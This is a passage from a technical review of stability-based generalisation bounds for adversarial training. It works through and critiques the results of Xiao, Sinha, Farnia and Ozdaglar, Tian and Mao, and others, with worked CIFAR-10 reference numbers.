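To prove this, let $x_1$ be a worst permitted input at $\theta_1$ and $x_2$ a worst permitted input at $\theta_2$. By Danskin's theorem, the gradients of $h$ are the gradients of $g$ at these inputs. We bound the difference between them in two steps. Changing the parameters from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ with the input fixed at $x_1$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|$. Changing the input from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with the parameters fixed at $\theta_2$ changes it by at most $L_z\|x_1 - x_2\|$, which is at most $2L_z\varepsilon$ because both inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. At a kink, a subgradient is a weighted average of gradients at worst inputs. The inequality holds for every pair of those gradients, so it also holds for their averages.

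Liu and colleagues add that the bound is tight. The loss $g = \theta x'$, which has $\beta = 0$ and $L_z = 1$, attains it. The adversarial loss is $h = \theta x + \varepsilon|\theta|$, whose slope jumps by exactly $2\varepsilon$ at $\theta = 0$.

In the logistic example with $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slope of $h$ jumps by $0.1$ at $\theta = 0$. The slope of $g$ there changes with the input at a rate of $0.5$, so using this rate as $L_z$, the lemma would bound the jump by $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. But $L_z$ has to hold for all parameters, and the rate reaches about $1.1$ for strongly negative $\theta$, which raises the bound to $0.22$. Liu and colleagues plot a mirror image of this example at radii of $0.6$ and $1.2$, where the jumps are $0.6$ and $1.2$. At the larger radius the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, and the adversarial loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$,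 where the model's output does not depend on its input.

Xiao and colleagues call a function $\eta$-approximately $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the parameters plus a constant $\eta$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives ordinary smoothness. The lemma implies that $h$ is approximately smooth with $\eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$. Every $L$-Lipschitz function is already $2L$-approximately smooth, because two gradients of length at most $L$ cannot differ by more than $2L$, so the lemma adds information only if $L_z\varepsilon$ is smaller than $L$. In the reference setting with $L = L_z = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\eta$ is about $0.063$, compared with $2L = 2$.

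### The bound for convex losses

Suppose that $g$ is convex in $\theta$ and that both runs draw the same example. The attack gives the first run the input $x_1$ and the second run $x_2$. If both runs used $x_1$, the step would be non-expansive, because $g$ at a fixed input is convex and smooth. Using $x_2$ instead changes the second run's gradient by at most $\eta$, so that run ends at most $\alpha\eta$ from where it would have been. Hence

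$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + \alpha\eta.$$

A step that draws the replaced example adds at most $2\alpha L$, as before. Averaging the two cases and adding up the steps gives the theorem of Xiao and colleagues:

$$\text{expected gap} \le L\left(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues for standard training.

The argument above does not require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to maximise the loss, so the theorem covers any attack that returns permitted inputs, including PGD. Xiao and colleagues give a longer proof that uses the maximum and adds a term for the attack's error. They take that term to mean that training with weak attacks generalises worse, but acknowledge that it cannot change the order of the bound. The shorter proof has no such term, so there is no theoretical reason to expect training with weak attacks to generalise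 differently.

In the reference setting, the extra term $L\eta\alpha T$ is about $6.3$. The corresponding term in the general non-smooth bound, $2L^2\alpha\sqrt{T}$, is only $2$. The extra term is the larger of the two once

$$T > \left(\frac{L}{L_z\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

which is about 1,000 steps here. With batches of 128 images, training on CIFAR-10 passes this point in its third epoch. At a radius of $2/255$ the crossover comes after about 16,000 steps, or 42 epochs. Some runs never draw the replaced example and stay identical, but taking account of them reduces both terms by the same factor and leaves the crossover where it is.

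Xiao and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on the general one. It is sharper early in training or for small radii, but weaker by the time robust overfitting begins, unless $L_z$ is much smaller than $L$. They do not measure either constant. If $L$ were ten times $L_z$, their bound would become the weaker one at a radius of $8/255$ after about 100,000 steps, which is beyond the end of a typical 200-epoch run.

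### Growth with the square root of the number of steps

If the attack finds the exact maximum, the same assumptions give a much lower bound. On the way to their theorem, Xiao and colleagues prove a version of co-coercivity for convex, approximately smooth losses. With $d$ again the difference between the two runs' gradients,

$$\langle d,\, \theta_t - \theta'_t\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\max\{0,\ \|d\| - \eta\}\big)^2.$$

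They use it only to show that a shared step adds at most $\alpha\eta$ to the distance. Applied to the squared distance, it gives more. Write $s = \|d\| - \eta$. If $s$ is positive and $\alpha \le 1/\beta$, then

$$\delta_{t+1}^2 \le \delta_t^2 - 2\alpha^2s^2 + \alpha^2(s + \eta)^2 = \delta_t^2 + \alpha^2\big(2\eta^2 - (s - \eta)^2\big) \le \delta_t^2 + 2\alpha^2\eta^2.$$

If $s$ is not positive, convexity alone limits the increase to $\alpha^2\eta^2$. The squared distance therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and the distance grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Treating the draws of the replaced example as in the general non-smooth case gives

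$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T \le \sqrt{2}\,\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{6L\alpha T}{n}.$$

This bound depends on $\varepsilon$ and grows no faster than the general one. The table shows the resulting bounds on the gap for convex losses, with the reference values of $n$, $\alpha$ and $L$.

| Bound | $T = 1{,}000$ | $T = 10{,}000$ | $T = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss (standard training) | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
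| Any Lipschitz loss | 0.63 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Approximately smooth, theorem of Xiao and colleagues | 0.63 | 6.3 | 63 |
| Approximately smooth, exact attack, squared distance | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The new bound requires an exact attack because it relies on the convexity of $h$. With a bad attack, the distance between two runs can grow in proportion to $T$. Take $g = \theta x'$ with $x = 0$, and suppose the attack returns the permitted input with the lowest loss instead of the highest. A run with positive $\theta$ then moves up by $\alpha\varepsilon$ at every step and a run with negative $\theta$ moves down by the same amount, so they separate by $2\alpha\varepsilon = \alpha\eta$ per step. PGD is far better than this attack, but nobody has shown that it is good enough for the $\sqrt{T}$ rate on a network.

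### The lower bound

Xiao and colleagues also prove that some convex, $L$-Lipschitz, $\eta$-approximately smooth losses have a parameter distance of at least order

$$\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\alpha T}{n}.$$

Their example uses the construction of Bassily and colleagues, with the ordinary loss multiplied by $\eta$. The calculation is for full-batch gradient descent, although the theorem is about SGD. When SGD draws examples at random, the first term needs an extra factor of $\min\{1, T/n\}$, because the runs stay identical until one of them draws the special example.

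The paper's own upper bound grows with $T$, so this lower bound does not match it, although the paper calls the lower bound matching in $\eta$. The lower bound matches the $\sqrt{T}$ bound above up to a constant factor once $T$ reaches $n$.

The theorem is about a class of functions that includes adversarial losses. Xiao and colleagues define the example $h$ directly, without a standard loss $g$ or an attacker, so they do not show that adversarial training can be this unstable. It can. Take an $\ell_\infty$ attack around the input $x = 0$, whose permitted inputs form a cube, and assign each of $D$ parameters to a different corner $v_i$. On ordinary examples, let

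$$g(\theta; x') = L_z\sum_{i=1}^{D}\max\{0,\ \varepsilon - \|x' - v_i\|_\infty\}\,(\theta_i - \nu).$$

The corners are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so at most one term is nonzero at any input. At corner $v_i$ the loss is $L_z\varepsilon(\theta_i - \nu)$, and at the centre it is zero. Its maximum over the cube is therefore

$$h(\theta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\max\{0,\ \theta_1 - \nu,\ \ldots,\ \theta_D - \nu\},$$

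which is the loss that Xiao and colleagues need, up to a factor of two. The special example carries a different label, for which the loss ignores the input. An input with 14 coordinates has 16,384 corners, enough for the 10,000 parameters of the reference setting.

This $g$ is linear in $\theta$, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues covers standard training on it at every step size. The theorem does not cover every step size for standard training on the construction that Xing and colleagues used to compare standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training on this loss is therefore less stable than standard training, but the losses of the two runs hardly differ, as in the construction of Bassily and colleagues.

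### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

If $h$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, a shared step shrinks the existing distance before it adds $\alpha\eta$, and the bound stops growing with $T$:

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{L\eta}{\mu} + \frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and the other reference values, the first term is about $0.63$ and the second is $0.0004$. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear for a strongly convex loss, though adversarial training would still do worse than standard training by an amount of order $\eta$. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, makes a convex loss strongly convex, but only slightly. Xiao and colleagues set it to $0.0005$ in their experiments, which makes $L\eta/\mu$ about 125.

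Without convexity, each shared step gives $\delta_{t+1} \le (1 + \alpha\beta)\,\delta_t + \alpha\eta$. Xiao and colleagues again need steps that shrink as $1/t$. In the published theorem of Xiao and colleagues, the loss lies between 0 and $B$, the step sizes are at most $1/(\beta t)$, and the bound is linear in $T$:

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{B\beta + (2L^2 + L\eta n)\,T}{\beta(n-1)}.$$

Later papers quote two different rates for this result. The linear bound is a special case of a theorem in the appendix, which allows step sizes up to $c/t$. With $q = \beta c$ and any $t_0$ from 1 to $n$,

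$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{Bt_0}{n-1} + \frac{2L^2 + L\eta n}{\beta(n-1)}\left(\frac{T}{t_0}\right)^{q}.$$

As in the smooth case, $t_0$ is a step before which SGD is unlikely to have drawn the replaced example. Setting $t_0 = 1$ and $q = 1$ gives the linear bound. Choosing $t_0$ to balance the two terms gives a bound of order $T^{q/(q+1)}$, as long as that $t_0$ is at most $n$. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) quote the $T^{q/(q+1)}$ rate and explain in a footnote that Xiao and colleagues had reported a conservative version.

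In the reference setting with $B = 1$ and $q = 1$, the linear bound is about 628, while the balanced bound, with $t_0$ of about 5,600, is $0.22$. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1, so the linear bound is informative only for the first 15 steps. The balanced bound stays below 1 for about 200,000 steps, but it is still roughly 40 times the bound of $0.0057$ for a smooth loss with the same steps.

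### When to stop training

A stability bound limits the gap, which tends to grow during training, while the training loss falls. Xiao and colleagues add the two together to bound the excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable. For a convex loss and a constant step size,

$$\text{excess risk} \le L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n} + \frac{R^2}{\alpha T} + L^2\alpha,$$

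where $R$ is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. Only the first term is specific to adversarial training. They propose it as an explanation of robust overfitting: at first the third term dominates and the bound falls, and later the first term dominates and the bound rises. The turning point is

$$T^* = \frac{R}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}.$$

With $R = 1$ and the reference values, $T^*$ is about 400 steps for adversarial training and about 15,800 for standard training. At $T^*$, the bound is $0.51$ for adversarial training and $0.023$ for standard training.

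This turning point comes from an upper bound, and a better bound moves it. Replacing $L\eta\alpha T$ with the $\sqrt{T}$ term for exact attacks, which comes with a slightly larger constant in the $1/n$ term, shifts the optimum to about 3,400 steps and lowers the bound to about $0.095$, even though the training is unchanged. The formula therefore supports the idea that stopping early can help, but it can't be used to decide when to stop. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point on held-out data.

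They apply the same theorem to two other common techniques. One is a cyclic schedule, in which the step size rises linearly from zero, then falls back to zero. If its peak is $2\alpha$, the step sizes add up to $\alpha T$, the same as with a constant step size of $\alpha$, so the bound improves only if the schedule needs fewer steps. The other is stochastic weight averaging, which uses the average of the parameters over the run. The distance between two runs grows roughly in proportion to time, so the average distance is about half the final one, and the bound halves from about $6.3$ to $3.1$.

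The factor of one half holds for a constant step size. If most of the movement comes early, as with a step size of $0.1$ for 100 epochs, $0.01$ for 50 and $0.001$ for 50, averaging lowers the bound by only about 27%. The standard-training part of the bound shrinks by the same factor, so this argument does not explain why averaging would help adversarial training in particular.

### Experiments with a fixed step size

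Xiao and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs. They used PGD attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in units of $1/255$. To match the theory, they fixed the step size at $0.01$ in one set of experiments.

Robust test accuracy still declined late in training, and it did so faster at larger radii, so robust overfitting does not require a cut in the step size. Explanations based on the cut must also account for these runs.

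The experiments are weaker evidence on whether jumps in the gradient are the cause. A larger radius raises $\eta$, but it also makes the task harder and changes the images that the network fits, so the same ordering would fit many other explanations. Xiao and colleagues also report that the decline is close to order $\varepsilon T$ at small radii and closer to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ at large ones, in line with their upper and lower bounds. They judged these rates from plots of accuracy without error bars, whereas the bounds concern parameter distances for convex losses. They did not measure the distance between paired runs, which Hardt and colleagues had measured for standard training.

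Their formula makes a more specific prediction, which they did not test. If $L$, $L_z$ and $R$ stay the same and the $1/n$ term is negligible, $T^*$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so robust accuracy should start to decline about $2.2$ times as early at a radius of 10 as at a radius of 2. Varying $L_z$ at a fixed radius would be a stronger test of cause. Xiao and colleagues suggest lowering $L_z$ with smooth activation functions or a penalty, but they propose this to improve training, not as a test.

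With the usual schedule, this bound has the same timing problem as the general non-smooth bound. The sum of the step sizes grows by only 5.5% over the second hundred epochs, when robust overfitting appears.

### Sample size and the constant $L_z$

The term $L\eta\alpha T$ does not depend on $n$, so for the same number of steps, the bound is about $6.3$ whether the training set holds 50,000 images or 50 million. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which more training data narrowed the robust generalisation gap. An upper bound that stays high is consistent with that result but cannot explain it.

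The proof has this weakness because it allows the attacker to switch between opposite ends of the permitted range at every shared step, even when the two runs are almost identical.

$L_z$ is also a worst case over all parameters and inputs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a local version that depends on $\theta$. In the logistic example, the global constant already overstates the jump by a factor of two, and for images the attacker's norm can make the constant far larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of size 1 under $\ell_\infty$ can have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. If the gradient changes at a rate of 1 per unit of Euclidean length, $L_z$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm may be as large as 55. At a radius of $8/255$, $\eta$ would then be about $3.5$. With $L = 1$, the Lipschitz property already bounds the jump by $2L = 2$, so the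 lemma would add no information.

### A bound that depends on the data

Wang and colleagues address another limitation of the theorem, which is that it gives the same bound for every data distribution and every starting point. They replace uniform stability with on-average stability, an average over random training sets and replacement examples, which also bounds the expected gap. Their main results cover at most one pass through the data, and for convex losses the bound is

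$$\left(L\eta + \frac{2\sigma L}{n}\right)\sum_t\alpha_t + \frac{4L}{n}\sqrt{\sum_t\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{r + \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\sum_t\alpha_t^2 + \eta L\sum_t\alpha_t}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient across examples, and $r$ is the excess risk at the starting point. A good starting point and consistent gradients lower the bound, but only through the terms with a factor of $1/n$. They don't change $L\eta\sum_t\alpha_t$, which is $6.3$ in the reference setting. The $1/n$ terms there add up to less than $0.01$ when $\sigma$ and $r$ are at most 1.

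Wang and colleagues' non-convex theorem replaces $\beta$ in the exponent by a quantity that depends on the average curvature of $h$ at the starting point. They assume that $h$ has second derivatives in $\theta$, and claim that these change by at most $2\varepsilon H_z$ plus a multiple of the parameter distance, where $H_z$ is the rate at which the second derivatives of $g$ change with the input. The proof equates the second derivatives of $h$ with those of $g$ at the worst input, which is incorrect in general because the worst input moves with $\theta$. For the earlier loss $g = \theta x' - x'^4/4$, the second derivative of $g$ in $\theta$ is zero, but that of $h = \tfrac34|\theta|^{4/3}$ grows without limit near zero.

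The proof then uses these second derivatives to bound the change in the gradient between two runs, but this bound fails at a kink. In the logistic example, the gradient changes by about $0.1$ between $\theta = -0.0001$ and $\theta = 0.0001$, and the curvature on each side of zero accounts for less than $0.0001$ of that change. The theorem therefore holds only when $h$ has no kinks between the two runs' parameters. It also requires very small steps. With $\beta = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the constant $c$ in $\alpha_t = c/t$ can be at most about $0.0015$, so when $L = 1$ an entire run can move the parameters by at most about $0.014$.

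Wang and colleagues' experiments with altered data are more informative. They trained an 18-layer network on versions of CIFAR-10 with small, deliberately misleading patterns added to both the training and the test images. With the training radius fixed at $4/255$, several kinds of pattern narrowed the robust generalisation gap. On CIFAR-100, strengthening one kind of pattern narrowed the gap further but also lowered robust test accuracy. The gap therefore varies widely at a single radius, which a constant $\eta$ defined by the worst case over all inputs cannot capture.

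### Random perturbations and networks of learners

Approximate smoothness has since become a tool for comparing training methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, studied probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes to the input. Across 229 trained models, they found that adversarial training usually improved this probability more than methods designed for the purpose, but had a larger generalisation error. Their theory uses the linear non-convex bound of Xiao and colleagues with

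$$\eta = 4L_z\varepsilon + 2L,$$

where $L$ and $L_z$ describe the network's outputs instead of its loss. This constant does not vanish at a radius of zero, so the bound does not reduce to the one for standard training. With $L = L_z = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attack contributes only about $0.13$ of the total of $2.13$. The theory therefore gives little support to the idea that the perturbation radius causes the larger error. A constant that shrinks to zero with the radius was available, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues also assume that the network's outputs are Lipschitz in the input.

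Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the convex theorem to a network of $K$ learners with $N$ examples each. At every step, each learner takes a gradient step on its own adversarial loss and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. Averaging cannot increase the typical distance between two runs, so the old proof carries over:

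$$\text{expected gap} \le 2L\left(L_z\varepsilon + \frac{L}{KN}\right)\sum_t\alpha_t.$$

Adding learners shrinks the second term but not the first. The bound is the same for every pattern of connections, but in the simulations a fully connected network had a smaller gap than isolated learners.

Those simulations used logistic regression with ten learners, ten examples each and 200 input features. The robust gap grew with both $\varepsilon$ and $T$, which Hosseini and colleagues take as confirmation of the theorem. But the step size of $0.03$ is about three times the theorem's limit, since inputs with 200 features of this kind give $\beta$ of about 100. The simulations also used an $\ell_2$ attack on a linear model, whose adversarial loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero. The two classes are far apart in this data, so training soon moves away from that point. The robust gap therefore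 grew with $\varepsilon$ even though training encountered almost no kinks.

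## Assuming the attack changes continuously with the parameters

If nearly equal parameters always led to nearly equal attacked inputs, the gradient of $h$ could not jump, and the stability bounds for smooth losses would apply. One way to establish this continuity is to assume that the loss has a single, well-rounded peak in the input, and another is to examine the algorithm that carries out the attack.

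### A single peak that moves slowly

Suppose that, for every $\theta$, the loss $g$ is $\lambda$-strongly concave in the attacked input $x'$ over the whole permitted range, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Then at most one input maximises the loss for each $\theta$. If two different inputs did, the loss at their midpoint would be higher than at either by at least $\lambda/8$ times the squared distance between them.

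The worst input also moves slowly. Let $x_1$ be the worst input at $\theta_1$ and $x_2$ the worst input at $\theta_2$, and leave the label out of the notation. Moving from $x_1$ towards $x_2$ cannot raise the loss at $\theta_1$ to first order, and moving from $x_2$ towards $x_1$ cannot raise it at $\theta_2$:

$$\langle \nabla_x g(\theta_1; x_1),\, x_2 - x_1\rangle \le 0, \qquad \langle \nabla_x g(\theta_2; x_2),\, x_1 - x_2\rangle \le 0.$$

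Strong concavity at $\theta_1$ gives

$$\lambda\|x_1 - x_2\|^2 \le \langle \nabla_x g(\theta_1; x_1) - \nabla_x g(\theta_1; x_2),\, x_2 - x_1\rangle.$$

Combining the three inequalities leaves only a change in the parameters at the fixed input $x_2$:

$$\lambda\|x_1 - x_2\|^2 \le \langle \nabla_x g(\theta_2; x_2) - \nabla_x g(\theta_1; x_2),\, x_2 - x_1\rangle \le L_z\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

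The last step uses $L_z$ for the rate at which the input gradient changes with $\theta$. Under Euclidean norms, this equals the rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the input, because both come from the same mixed second derivative. Dividing by $\lambda\|x_1 - x_2\|$ shows that the worst input moves by at most $L_z/\lambda$ times the change in $\theta$.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of $h$ then changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, plus $L_z$ times the rate at which the worst input moves. So $h$ is smooth with constant

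$$\beta + \frac{L_z^2}{\lambda}.$$

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved this lemma in a slightly more general form. Kanai and colleagues found the same constant for a single local peak, but their method did not cover the edge of an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The argument above covers the edge because it only requires the set of permitted inputs to be convex.

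The loss $g = \theta x' - \lambda x'^2/2$, with $x'$ between $-1$ and $1$, attains the constant. Its worst input is $\theta/\lambda$ until that reaches the edge of the range, and so

$$h(\theta) = \begin{cases} \theta^2/(2\lambda) & \text{if } |\theta| \le \lambda, \\ |\theta| - \lambda/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the absolute value with its corner rounded off. Here $\beta = 0$ and $L_z = 1$, and the slope of $h$ changes at a rate of exactly $1/\lambda$ near zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the rounded part narrows, and at $\lambda = 0$ the corner returns. Strict concavity without a fixed minimum curvature is not enough to bound how fast the slope changes, as we saw with the earlier loss $\theta x' - x'^4/4$.

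### Recovering the standard rate

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, used this property to bound the generalisation gap of minimax learning, in which one set of variables is chosen to minimise a loss and another to maximise it. They focused mainly on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a network trained to detect generated images. But they also analysed GDmax, an algorithm that solves the maximisation completely before each descent step. Its stochastic version is adversarial training with an exact attack.

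Once $h$ is smooth, the theorems of Hardt and colleagues apply directly. In the reference setting ($n = 50{,}000$, $T = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $L = \beta = 1$), the bound for convex losses is again $2L^2\alpha T/n = 0.004$, compared with $6.3$ from approximate smoothness at a radius of $8/255$. The only new requirement is that the step size be at most 2 divided by the smoothness constant of $h$. With $L_z = 1$, this holds for every $\lambda$ above about $0.005$. For losses that are also $\mu$-strongly convex in $\theta$, Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain $2L^2/(\mu n)$, the same expression as for standard training.

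The size of $\lambda$ matters more without convexity, because the smoothness constant then appears in an exponent. With step sizes of $1/t$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is $0.0057$ for standard training. For adversarial training, it is about $0.018$ when $\lambda = 1$ and about $0.11$ when $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the bound approaches $T/n = 0.2$. This limit is itself a bound that requires no assumption on the gradient, because it follows from the chance that SGD ever draws the replaced example.

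The constant that Farnia and Ozdaglar give for the smoothness of $h$ is too small. They let $\ell$ bound the rate of change of the gradient in $\theta$ and $x'$ together, and state that $h$ is smooth with constant $\ell + \ell^2/(2\lambda)$. For $g = \theta^2/2 + 3\theta x' - x'^2/2$ with no limit on $x'$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\ell = \sqrt{10}$, so their constant is about $8.2$. But the worst input is $x' = 3\theta$, so $h = 5\theta^2$, and its slope changes at a rate of 10. The formula $\beta + L_z^2/\lambda$ gives the correct value, $1 + 9 = 10$. The error makes the exponent of $T$ in their non-convex bound for GDmax too low but does not affect the factor of $1/n$.

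None of these bounds contains the perturbation radius. Xiao and colleagues object that a rate of $L\alpha T/n$ does not match the poor generalisation of adversarial training in practice. The rate is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if its assumptions hold, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt one of them, strong concavity.

### Most classification losses curve the other way

Even logistic regression violates the assumption. The second derivative of $\log(1 + \exp(-y\theta x'))$ with respect to $x'$ is $\theta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label. This is never negative, so the loss is convex in the input. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the worst input in the one-parameter example was always $0.9$ or $1.1$, and it jumped between them at $\theta = 0$.

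The loss of a ReLU network also fails to be strongly concave in the input. The network divides the input space into regions and is linear in each one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs, so the loss is convex in the input within each region. It can bend downwards only at the boundaries between regions, whereas strong concavity requires it to bend downwards everywhere. With a smooth activation, the loss can be strongly concave in some places, but not over the whole input space, because a strongly concave function eventually falls below zero and cross-entropy never does.

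When Mądry and colleagues attacked one image repeatedly, the searches ended at scattered points. This is evidence against the assumption for trained networks, because a strongly concave loss has only one peak and successful searches would all have ended near it. Zhang, Wang and Arora call even plain concavity in the input a strong assumption.

### A penalty in place of the radius

Sinha and colleagues make the inner problem strongly concave by changing it. Their attacker may move the input any distance but pays for the move. With a penalty weight $\kappa$, and the squared Euclidean length as the price, the loss becomes

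$$h_\kappa(\theta; z) = \max_{x'}\Big[g(\theta; (x', y)) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|x' - x\|^2\Big].$$

Let $\beta_x$ be the fastest rate at which the input gradient of $g$ changes with the input. The loss $g$ then curves upwards by at most $\beta_x$, while the penalty curves downwards by exactly $\kappa$. If $\kappa > \beta_x$, the expression in brackets is strongly concave with $\lambda = \kappa - \beta_x$, and $h_\kappa$ is smooth with constant $\beta + L_z^2/(\kappa - \beta_x)$. The penalty does not involve $\theta$, so $h_\kappa$ is also convex in $\theta$ whenever $g$ is.

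In the one-parameter logistic model, $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, so any $\kappa$ above $\theta^2/4$ is enough. In the earlier example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, now with $\kappa = 2.9$, the attacker moves the input to about $0.9$ at $\theta = 1$, as far as the hard radius of $0.1$ allowed. At $\theta = 0.1$ the input moves only to about $0.984$, because the loss rises too slowly there to offset the penalty for moving further, and at $\theta = 0$ it stays at $1$. As $\theta$ passes through zero, the worst input therefore passes smoothly through $1$ instead of jumping from $1.1$ to $0.9$, and the slope of the loss at $\theta = 0$ is $-0.5$ from both sides.

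The same penalty fails for large weights. With $\kappa = 2.9$, the condition holds only while $|\theta|$ is below about $3.4$. Near $\theta = 5.8$, the penalised loss has two equally high peaks, close to $x' = 1$ and $x' = -1$. As $\theta$ increases past that point, the attacker switches to the distant peak, and $h_\kappa$ has a kink there. A penalty chosen at the start of training may therefore be too weak by the end if the weights grow.

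A strong penalty keeps the loss smooth but rules out large attacks. At the worst input, the gradient of $g$ balances the gradient of the penalty, so the attacker moves the input by $\|\nabla_x g\|/\kappa$. Since $\kappa$ exceeds $\beta_x$, this distance is at most the steepest slope of $g$ divided by $\beta_x$. In the logistic model, this limit is $4/|\theta|$, which shrinks as the weights grow.

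The penalised loss still says something about attacks with a hard radius. Any input within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ pays at most $\kappa\varepsilon^2/2$, and so

$$h(\theta; z) \le h_\kappa(\theta; z) + \frac{\kappa\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

This guarantee is weak for the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10. Moving all 3,072 colour values by $8/255$ is a change of Euclidean length $1.74$, which adds about $1.5\kappa$ to the bound. A model that gives each of the ten classes equal probability has a loss of $2.3$ under any attack. The bound exceeds that loss once $\kappa$ is above about $1.5$, and a deep network may well need a larger $\kappa$.

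Sinha and colleagues do not claim to cover such attacks. Their method targets small to moderate robustness, and they say it becomes a heuristic like the others when the penalty weight is small, which allows large perturbations. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it matched or outperformed standard forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. At the penalty weight they chose, the inner problem for the trained network was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The stability theorem requires strong concavity for every image and at every set of parameters reached during training.

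The repair also requires a smooth activation. At a ReLU kink the slope in the input can jump upwards, and no finite penalty can offset that jump. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Their MNIST experiments use exponential linear units, which replace the ReLU's corner with an exponential curve. Their generalisation bounds depend on the size of the whole class of models, not on stability, and they concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

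### The attack as a map

Tian and Mao drop concavity and treat the attack as a map. Given the parameters and an example, an attack $\pi$ returns a permitted input $\pi(\theta; z)$, which need not be the worst one. They ask how far this input moves when the parameters change. The expansiveness of the attack is the largest ratio

$$q_r(\pi) = \sup \frac{\|\pi(\theta; z) - \pi(\theta'; z)\|}{\|\theta - \theta'\|}$$

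over all examples $z$ and all pairs of parameters more than $r$ apart. At $r = 0$ it is the Lipschitz constant of the attack, written $q$ below. For the exact attack on a $\lambda$-strongly concave loss, $q$ is at most $L_z/\lambda$.

Tian and Mao's framework allows the attack used for testing to differ from the one used for training. They write $J$ for the evaluation attack and measure generalisation by the loss $g(\theta; (J(\theta; z), y))$. This loss is $h$ if $J$ is the exact attack, and $g$ if $J$ leaves the input unchanged. If $J$ is PGD, it is the loss measured in experiments.

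The proof follows two runs, as before. On a shared example, suppose first that both runs use the same attacked input. For a loss that need not be convex, the distance then grows by a factor of at most $1 + \alpha\beta$. The inputs really differ by up to $q\delta_t$, which changes the gradient by at most $L_z q\,\delta_t$. Hence

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \big(1 + \alpha\beta + \alpha L_z q\big)\,\delta_t.$$

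Approximate smoothness adds a fixed amount $2\alpha L_z\varepsilon$ at this point. Here the addition is proportional to $\delta_t$, so runs that have not yet separated stay together. Only steps that draw the replaced example start a separation, and they contribute $2\alpha L/n$ on average. The expected distance is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\alpha L}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(1 + \alpha\beta + \alpha L_z q\big)^t,$$

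which falls as $1/n$ when $T$ and $q$ stay fixed. If $g$ changes by at most $L_x$ times the change in the input, multiplying by $L + L_x\,q(J)$ turns this into a bound on the gap under the evaluation attack.

Tian and Mao present the dependence on $n$ as an improvement on the bound of Xiao and colleagues, which does not vanish with more data. They also point out that every attack with radius $\varepsilon$ satisfies approximate smoothness with the same constant. A bound based on that constant is therefore the same whether the attack changes continuously or jumps.

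### The price of the smaller dependence on $n$

The growth with $T$ cancels most of this gain. Tian and Mao allow any step size up to $1/\beta$ and put the largest one into their theorem, which makes the bound on the distance for non-convex losses

$$\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2 + \frac{qL_z}{\beta}\Big)^t.$$

Even if the attack never moves the input, so that $q = 0$, this sum grows as $2^T/n$. With 50,000 examples and $L = \beta = 1$, it exceeds 1 after about 15 steps. With the actual step size of $0.01$, it does so after about 1,000 steps, or less than three passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Step sizes that shrink as $1/t$ would avoid the exponential growth. The argument is the same as for ordinary smooth losses, with $\beta + L_z q$ in place of $\beta$.

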